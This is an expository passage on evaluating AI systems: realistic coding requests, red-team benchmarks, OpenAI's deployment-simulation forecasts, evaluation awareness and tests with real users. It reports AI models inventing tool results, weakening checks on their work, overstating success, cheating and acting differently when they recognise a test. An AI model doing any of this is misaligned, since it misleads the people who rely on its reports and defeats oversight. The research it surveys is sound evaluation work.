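MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. Their scores are close in both columns, so the order could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap had changed, counting a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least two of its three runs. The gap moved 3.7 points in MiMo's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3. But this is only one of 21 pairs of models, and the gap in average success rate moved only 1.5 points. The evidence that realistic requests lower scores is much stronger than the evidence that they change the ranking.

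### Which missing information mattered

The team then tested four of the models on versions that differed in one respect at a time. Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. The average change in success was 0.0 points on bug fixes and −1.8 points on feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant.

For bug fixes, removing the miscellaneous detail, the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points, and this drop was significant for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model.

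An evaluator who shortens benchmark questions to the average length of real ones may still get the wrong answer, because the test has to leave out the same information that users leave out. On bug fixes, requests with the problem and the desired behaviour scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher than requests with the problem and miscellaneous detail.

Part of the drop may come from the grading, because the tests check the behaviour described in the full issue. If a request says only that the program crashes on empty input, an agent might reasonably return an error message. A real user might accept either that or an empty list, but the agent fails if the tests expect an empty list.

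### Limits of the comparison

RealSWE covers only the first request in each conversation. A user who sees the wrong fix can explain what they wanted, so success rates by the end of a conversation could be higher than these figures.

The 718 requests are also fewer than half of the 1,589 first requests for code or debugging in the data. Kim and colleagues removed the other 871, mostly because another program had written or wrapped the text, including 523 plans drafted by the coding agent Claude Code. Removing such texts makes sense in a study of how people write, but a deployed model still receives them. If all 871 were detailed, bare requests would make up only about 40% of the total. An organisation that wants to forecast an agent's overall success should keep such inputs and report them separately.

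A language model did both the sorting and the rephrasing, and people who checked samples of 100 mostly agreed with it. But a careful bug report with sentences removed may still differ from a request that was short from the start. The seven models also did not include the strongest coding models of the time, which may be better at inferring what a user left out.

### Passing tests and being accepted

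Even with realistic requests, a benchmark can mislead if it judges success by a different standard than users do. Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge proposed changes into the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The agents' models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

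Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. They rejected changes for poor style, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the problem.

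The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do. The result does show that the test pass rate overstated the share of changes ready to merge.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria it meets, including readability and style.

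In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output was correct, so the code would pass a test of its output. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of a long warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

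Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers than the previous version, 1.1, and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part. A thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third place to sixth among the eight models compared.

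Stricter grading may explain these falls, but so may the tasks themselves, which now require larger changes in larger projects. A model could score 45.5% by clearing the blockers on half of the tasks and earning 91% of the marks on those, so the score is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

The right standard also depends on who uses the result. A researcher who needs a script for one afternoon may care only that it runs. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as a measure of real success without evidence that it is one. They recommend first listing the people a system affects and what each is trying to do. In their example of a company choosing a coding assistant, junior engineers, security engineers and managers have different goals that a single pass rate would hide.

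At the clinics, a summary can be fluent but misleading. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a summary that changes a "possible drug reaction" to a "drug allergy". A grader scoring overall quality might barely mark it down, but a doctor who relied on it might withhold a drug the patient needs.

### Red-team prompts and ordinary queries

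Safety test prompts also differ from real requests. In a red-team test, evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two widely used red-team benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by wording and by a neural network's representation of meaning. The benchmark prompts were three to three and a half times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

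That ratio partly reflects how narrow the benchmarks are, since real queries cover so many subjects that they may not resemble one another much either. But the benchmarks also differed from the real queries on two measures of the distance between whole collections. By those measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents ordinary use.

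Kaur notes that the real queries show ordinary use, but a deployed model also receives deliberate attacks. Red-team benchmarks are meant to resemble those attacks and may do so well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

A developer needs to test a model on both attacks and ordinary requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack and the model gives harmful output on 2% of attacks. Attacks then cause harm in one request in 50,000. If the model also gives harmful advice on one in 10,000 ordinary requests, ordinary use causes about five times as much harm as attacks do, and even a perfect red-team score would not reveal it.

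The number of prompts matters as well. By the rule of three, showing that a model's rate of harmful output is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure, and AdvBench has only 520. Many benchmark prompts are variations on a template, and they provide less information than independent ones. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

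where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274.

### Benchmark, generalized and deployment accuracy

The NIST distinction between benchmark accuracy, on a fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy, on all similar questions, comes from Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The two have the same average but different margins of error. A model's results vary for two reasons: it may answer the same question differently on different runs, and some questions are harder than others. Let W be the average variance between runs of the same question, and B the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. With n questions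 and k runs of each, the margins for a 95% interval are roughly

benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √( W / (n × k) )

generalized accuracy: 1.96 × √( B / n + W / (n × k) )

The first formula has no B because the list of questions is fixed. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model gets 120 right on every run, 40 wrong on every run, and each of the other 40 right half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, W is 0.05 and B is 0.16. With five runs per question, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 5.7 for generalized accuracy. With 100 runs, the margins are 0.3 and 5.6 points. More runs can almost eliminate the margin for benchmark accuracy, but reducing the margin for generalized accuracy by much requires more questions.

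Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. This gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. It can also help identify faulty questions. NIST reports that on one science benchmark, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models.

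Accuracy in deployment differs from both quantities. It is the share of real requests that the system handles acceptably, with its usual tools and by its users' standard. If SWE-bench were ten times larger but drawn from the same sources, about 7% of its problems would still be bare. Suppose the model above solves 70% of fully described problems and 60% of bare ones, and 88% of requests are bare. It would solve about 61% of requests, which is below the interval of 64% to 76% for generalized accuracy. In its report on monitoring deployed systems, NIST (2026) says that measurement after deployment is necessary to validate that a system works as expected in real conditions.

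### Whether open-ended use has a distribution

Deployment accuracy is an average over a distribution of requests. Mukundan and colleagues argue that for open-ended use of a language model, nobody has good grounds for specifying that distribution. Assigning a probability to every possible input does not show that future requests will follow those probabilities. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer, the interface and the surrounding work. We cannot identify the process that will produce future conversations from past ones alone. They conclude that a benchmark average cannot guarantee deployment accuracy without a justified link between test and use.

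One could reply that every deployment has this problem. The clinics' future patients may also differ from last year's, but a sample of last year's patients is still useful evidence. Similarly, a random sample of last month's requests gives a sound estimate of how well a model did that month, whatever process produced those requests.

The objection is stronger when a system's outputs affect its later inputs. A chatbot's answer shapes the user's next message, whereas an X-ray system's alert doesn't affect the next patient's X-ray. A new model that asks more questions will therefore get different replies from those in the old logs. Users also find new uses for a general-purpose chatbot as it improves. The objection is strongest for long conversations with such a chatbot and weaker for first requests to a single-purpose tool.

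Mukundan and colleagues accept that evaluators may be able to defend a test distribution for a bounded workflow. If the clinics' assistant did nothing but draft a letter each time a radiologist signed a report, its inputs would be the clinics' reports, which an evaluator can sample. For broader uses, they recommend testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims. They want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers. A vendor could then say that a model drafts acceptable letters from English chest X-ray reports, but not that it is "90% accurate".

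### Building a test set from an organisation's own logs

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide from January 2026 and notes that such benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The draft asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures what they want to know or is only a proxy for it, according to ExecutiveGov. An organisation with logs can often test on its own requests instead. For the clinics' assistant, the steps might be:

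1. Write down which staff, tasks, languages, tools and model version the result will cover, and what share of acceptable answers would count as a pass.
2. Draw conversations at random from a full year of logs, or from a pilot if the assistant is new. Keep garbled and abandoned requests. The logs will contain little from staff who gave up on the assistant, so ask some of them what they had wanted it to do.
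3. Save everything the model received, including earlier messages, attached reports and text that other software added. Restore patients' records to their state at the time, or the assistant may find the answer in a later note.
4. Replace names and other personal details with invented ones, but leave the spelling mistakes and missing information. Check that the law and the clinics' privacy rules allow this use of private conversations.
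5. Label each request by task and by the information it contains. If an important kind is rare, such as questions about urgent findings, sample more of it and weight the results.
6. Agree on the standard of success with the staff who use the answers. Have two of them judge each answer independently, and mix in some answers written by colleagues to see how often the reviewers accept human work.
7. Run the assistant several times on each request with the clinics' usual tools and instructions, and without signs of a test, which a model may recognise and react to.
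8. Allow for repeated requests from the same person when calculating the margin of error. If 80 staff supply five requests each, with a correlation of 0.1, the 400 requests are worth about 286. At 80% accuracy, the margin is then 4.6 points instead of 3.9.
9. Keep the test set from the vendor, report red-team prompts separately, and add new requests regularly, because staff will change how they ask as they learn what works.

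## Replaying real conversations to predict behaviour after release

An organisation that keeps its users' requests can also use them to decide whether to switch to a new model. If the vendor of the clinics' assistant offers an upgrade, the clinics could run last month's requests through the new model and read its answers before staff rely on them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this on a far larger scale to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe this method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

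### From old conversations to a forecast

The evaluators work through these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of fault that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list of known faults.
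5. Write grading instructions for each fault and freeze them. A language model then grades every reply, and the share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
6. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

Suppose a nurse asks the clinics' assistant to summarise an X-ray report, then types "any change since last yr?" The replay keeps both of the nurse's messages and the old model's summary, and the new model answers the second message. As with any old log, the nurse's second message might have been different if the new model had written the summary. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

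Freezing the graders prevents anyone from changing the definition of a fault once the results are in, but it does not make the graders accurate. If a grader misses half of all invented facts, it will do so before and after release, and the forecast can match the observed rate even though both are too low.

### Four releases and 20 kinds of fault

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team forecast each later model's behaviour from conversations with the model before it. Of the 20 kinds of fault they tracked, 11 were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as inventing search results.

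The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts do not cover those uses.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The team could not have fitted these to the observed rates, but only the March forecasts could have informed a decision about whether to release the model.

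### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler ways to forecast. One was to use OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume each fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

The challenging prompts cover only nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of these, the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27, the replay was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

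Part of the gap between the replay's 12 correct predictions and the challenging prompts' 7 comes from one category, extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so these prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases, and Williams and colleagues counted all three predictions as misses. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Only 4 of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the one release forecast without knowledge of the outcome.

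The replay also estimates how often each fault will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. For a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
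|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Facts the model's reasoning shows to be invented | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a web search tool as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the replay did not beat the forecast of no change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the observed count is under a given forecast. If K of N replies have a fault and the forecast rate is p, it is

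score = −[ K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p) ] / N

and lower is better. Common faults and large underestimates have the most effect on it. The replay lost most ground on invented facts and calculator use, and gained almost as much on tool results as it lost on invented facts. The other 17 faults made little difference, so the overall verdict rests on three.

The replay was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. Splitting the faults this way favours the replay, because a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group. Nobody knows before release which group a fault will fall into, either. A developer could still treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate, which a no-change forecast can never provide.

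The evidence that replay predicts exact rates better than challenging prompts is also less firm than it looks. The advantage was not statistically significant with the March forecasts (p = 0.13) but was with the April ones (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found an error in the challenging-prompt estimates. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, which Williams and colleagues say should not count as confirmation.

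### Why the replay environment caused the largest errors

The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Such an error can arise because users send different messages to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two factors:

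forecast / observed = ( replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations ) × ( replay of new conversations / observed )

In the first bracket, the model and the replay environment are the same, and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment or from chance. The two brackets can partly cancel each other.

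If the replay's environment had been perfect, the largest error for any of the 20 faults would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the miss on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. This makes sense for a fault that involves a tool, because GPT-5.4 can misuse its browser as often in the replay as in ChatGPT only if the browser is offered and responds in the same way in both. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Users' messages probably mattered less because the old and new conversations came from the same product only a few months apart.

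Any evaluator can run a similar check before testing a new model. If the clinics replay their current assistant's own recent conversations and the known faults appear much more or less often than they did in use, something is wrong with the replay.

The period from which conversations are sampled also matters. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

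### Agents that change outside systems

Replay is hardest for agents, which may issue hundreds of commands to edit files, query databases or send messages. The files and databases have usually changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools and write the response that each command would have produced. The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gave the simulator four aids:

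- the original session, so that the same command gets the same response, including any failure such as a service outage;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can safely run commands;
- a database of commands and responses from other sessions;
- access to network services that allows reading but not changing anything.

A separate model then had to pick the real continuation of each session from a pair in which the other was simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the same as guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in real use.

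These results come from sessions for which OpenAI had saved all the code, but many agents work with systems that nobody can copy so completely. The original session also becomes a less useful guide when the new model takes different steps. For example, if the clinics' assistant could book appointments, the simulator would have to invent the calendar's response to any booking the old model had never tried.

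### Rare harms and new features

A replay can reveal only faults that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would take about 30 million. Evaluators could instead sample more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and weight the results, as the clinics' radiologists did with alerts, but they would need some idea of which conversations those are.

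Smaller organisations reach this limit much sooner. If the clinics replay 20,000 requests and find no faults of a given kind, the true rate could still be 15 per 100,000. Six of the 11 kinds of harmful content were rarer than that in GPT-5.4's replies.

Evidence that the audit can find new faults is also limited. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release, but this fault was fairly common and was the only new one the team knew of. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new type of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no such behaviour occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, assuming the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample.

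Old conversations are a poor guide to how a model will behave with features that did not exist when those conversations took place. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company then built new tests from those incidents. It argued that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in real use, since a series of permitted steps can lead to a harmful result.

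For these reasons, OpenAI treats replay as a supplement to other methods. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists replay alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour.

### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers cannot replay them. OpenAI tested whether these researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to earlier OpenAI models, and users agreed to let their conversations be released with identifying details removed.

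The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The fault rates predicted from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell common faults from rare ones, but not to detect a modest change between two releases.

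Graders use a model's reasoning to judge faults such as deception, but outsiders usually cannot see it. Withholding it from graders raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by fault. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that, in a companion analysis with two more models, errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled when the grader could not see the reasoning.

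Sheahan and Carroll also found that errors were about 37 times larger for six faults linked to tool use, such as lying about a tool's output, than for the other faults. WildChat contains little tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

They then used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For 11 of these models, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models because OpenAI made it. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because OpenAI made that judge too.

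Public records of agents at work are starting to appear. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, the collection used to compare coding requests with benchmarks, and the rest came from Transluce staff. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In Transluce's sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Zhang measured past behaviour and did not forecast a new model's, but the difference between the two sources shows that a forecast could depend heavily on whose sessions an evaluator replays.

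### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Replayed conversations also resemble real use more closely than invented tests do. This helps because a language model can often recognise a test, which is known as evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it would in use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026), a survey of the evidence, lists making tests resemble deployment among the main remedies.

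Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model, the detector, and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they searched for metagaming, which OpenAI defines in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model may metagame without deciding whether it is being tested.

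| Source of transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
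| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

In every group of traditional tests, the detector classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called *solution.py*. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

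A detector's success shows that a transcript contains clues, but not that the model noticed them while working. The detector recognised nearly every transcript from all 15 tests in the scheming group, yet in eight of those tests the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. Almost all the mentions came from one test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. However, the model may notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

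The replay's figures are close to those for real use, but they come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. A new model would be given a history containing an older model's replies, which might be a clue that the conversation is a replay. This comparison could not detect the effect of that clue.

### What the model takes the test to be about

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in tests at OpenAI with their decisions in comparable situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which a warning, restriction or obstacle came up. All six models made safe decisions less often in the tests than in use, so a developer who relied on such tests would overestimate how often the agents make unsafe decisions in use. Developers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave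 well in tests and worse in use.

Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was meant to measure changed their success rates substantially. The rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or wrong. The gap between tests and use was also largest for the models whose reasoning most often named a wrong objective.

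Suppose an agent has to free disk space and finds a folder marked "do not delete without approval". It may delete the folder if it thinks it is being tested on finishing the job, but it will probably stop and ask if it thinks it is being tested on respecting restrictions. OpenAI's work on metagaming describes a similar mistake, in which a model correctly recognises an alignment test but concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

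Hsu and Arnesen's experiment shows that a stated objective can change test results, but it does not show that wrong guesses caused the whole gap. The test situations may have been harder than the real ones. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a related problem, evaluation-deployment mismatch, in which a model might believe that a test is real and still act differently in use because the test represents the wrong job. In its example, a model designs a company's security systems in the test but does different security work once deployed.

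Other studies have found that mentioning a test can change how models behave. *WARP* (2026) examined six models on four benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the material that a web-browsing agent reads. On one benchmark, adding an explicit sign of a test reduced the share of successful attacks by 10.9 percentage points, while other text of the same length did not. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which two Anthropic models were told that their task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

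The results may differ because the models differ, but the wording could also matter. A sentence about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at what the evaluator is looking for, whereas "you are being evaluated" does not. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) supports this distinction. Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A method that suppresses every mention of testing could therefore make a model look safer or less safe, depending on which kind of mention it mostly removes.

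Knowing how often a model notices a test is thus not enough to correct a safety score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the report gives little or no information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

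An evaluator can measure part of the effect by running each test with no stated objective, with the correct objective, and with a plausible but wrong one. If success rates differ widely, the ordinary score partly reflects how well the model guesses the test's purpose. The evaluator can also compare all three scores with the agent's decisions in similar real sessions, if there are any.

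## Testing the system with the people who will use it

Replaying a conversation tests a model's next reply but not what a person does after reading it. People choose what to enter and which outputs to believe, and they adjust how they work once a system is in place. At the clinics, the X-ray system flags 172 of every 200 ill patients, but only about one alert in nine is correct. If the radiologist tires of false alerts and leaves a random fifth of the flagged images in the ordinary queue, about 138 of the 200 patients get an early reading. That is 69%, below the clinics' 75% minimum, even though the software's sensitivity is still 86%.

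The radiologist could also trust the system too much. Suppose the remaining 28 ill patients get no alert, and a careful reading of their images finds the disease in 90% of them, or about 25. If the radiologist starts to skim images without alerts and finds it in only 70%, or about 20, five more people go undiagnosed. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing clinical AI, names alert fatigue and this kind of over-reliance, called automation bias, as harms that can cancel the benefit of an accurate system.

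### Members of the public with medical questions

In a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues compared language models working alone with people using them. The updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the results. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the conditions that might be involved and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group did not.

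The models did well alone, but people using them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found that people and models did not exchange all the information they needed, and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions.

Suppose a model names the right condition in 90% of cases when it receives the full description, but in only 60% when it receives what people type. If people then accept the right suggestion half the time, only 30% get the right answer from the model. A benchmark of full descriptions would give 90%, a replay of real messages would give 60%, and only a test with people would reveal the 30%. An evaluator who records all three figures also learns what to fix. A large drop between the first and second figures suggests that the model should ask more questions, and a large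 drop between the second and third suggests that its answers are hard to use.

Medical training may not solve the problem. In a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, which *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model again did well alone. A trial that small could easily miss a modest benefit, though. Bean and colleagues' participants were making decisions about imaginary illnesses, whereas someone with real chest pain can describe symptoms that aren't in any script and has more reason to read the answer carefully.

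### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine tests with and without people in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning travel.

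Every task had three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by suggesting a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people used the application for a goal of their own, such as planning a meal around their diet, and continued until they had what they needed. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

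NIST converted the answers to a risk scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst, and combined them into a score for each kind of test. An application's overall score was the highest of its three test scores. The table shows the three examples that NIST (2025) published.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
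| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner did worst on the script and much better with field testers, while the TV guide did worst with field testers. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three explanations for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle automated single prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled ordinary use. All eight scripted prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

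The detailed scores count against the first explanation. Annotators gave the meal planner's basic functioning a risk score of 9.00 on the script but 1.88 in field testing. Lenient users cannot have caused that difference, because they did not give the scores. However, the script's results come from a small sample, so chance may have contributed.

Annotators also checked whether the applications broke their rules, and found a violation in 49 of the 267 judgements that NIST calls calibrated, or 18%. In some of the conversations, red teamers were trying to cause violations, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the applications would break their rules in use.

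Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the three models, since the pilot's analysis did not include margins of error and each model did a different task. Only 19 people took part in field testing. A problem that would affect one user in 20 has a 38% chance of affecting none of 19 testers. The pilot is therefore more useful as a demonstration of a method than as a measurement of any product. NIST followed it in September 2026 with a manual for planning similar evaluations. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme does not certify systems.

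### Silent trials

Recruited testers can reveal confusion and misuse before anyone depends on a system, but they don't use the organisation's equipment or follow its routines. The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people handling those cases.

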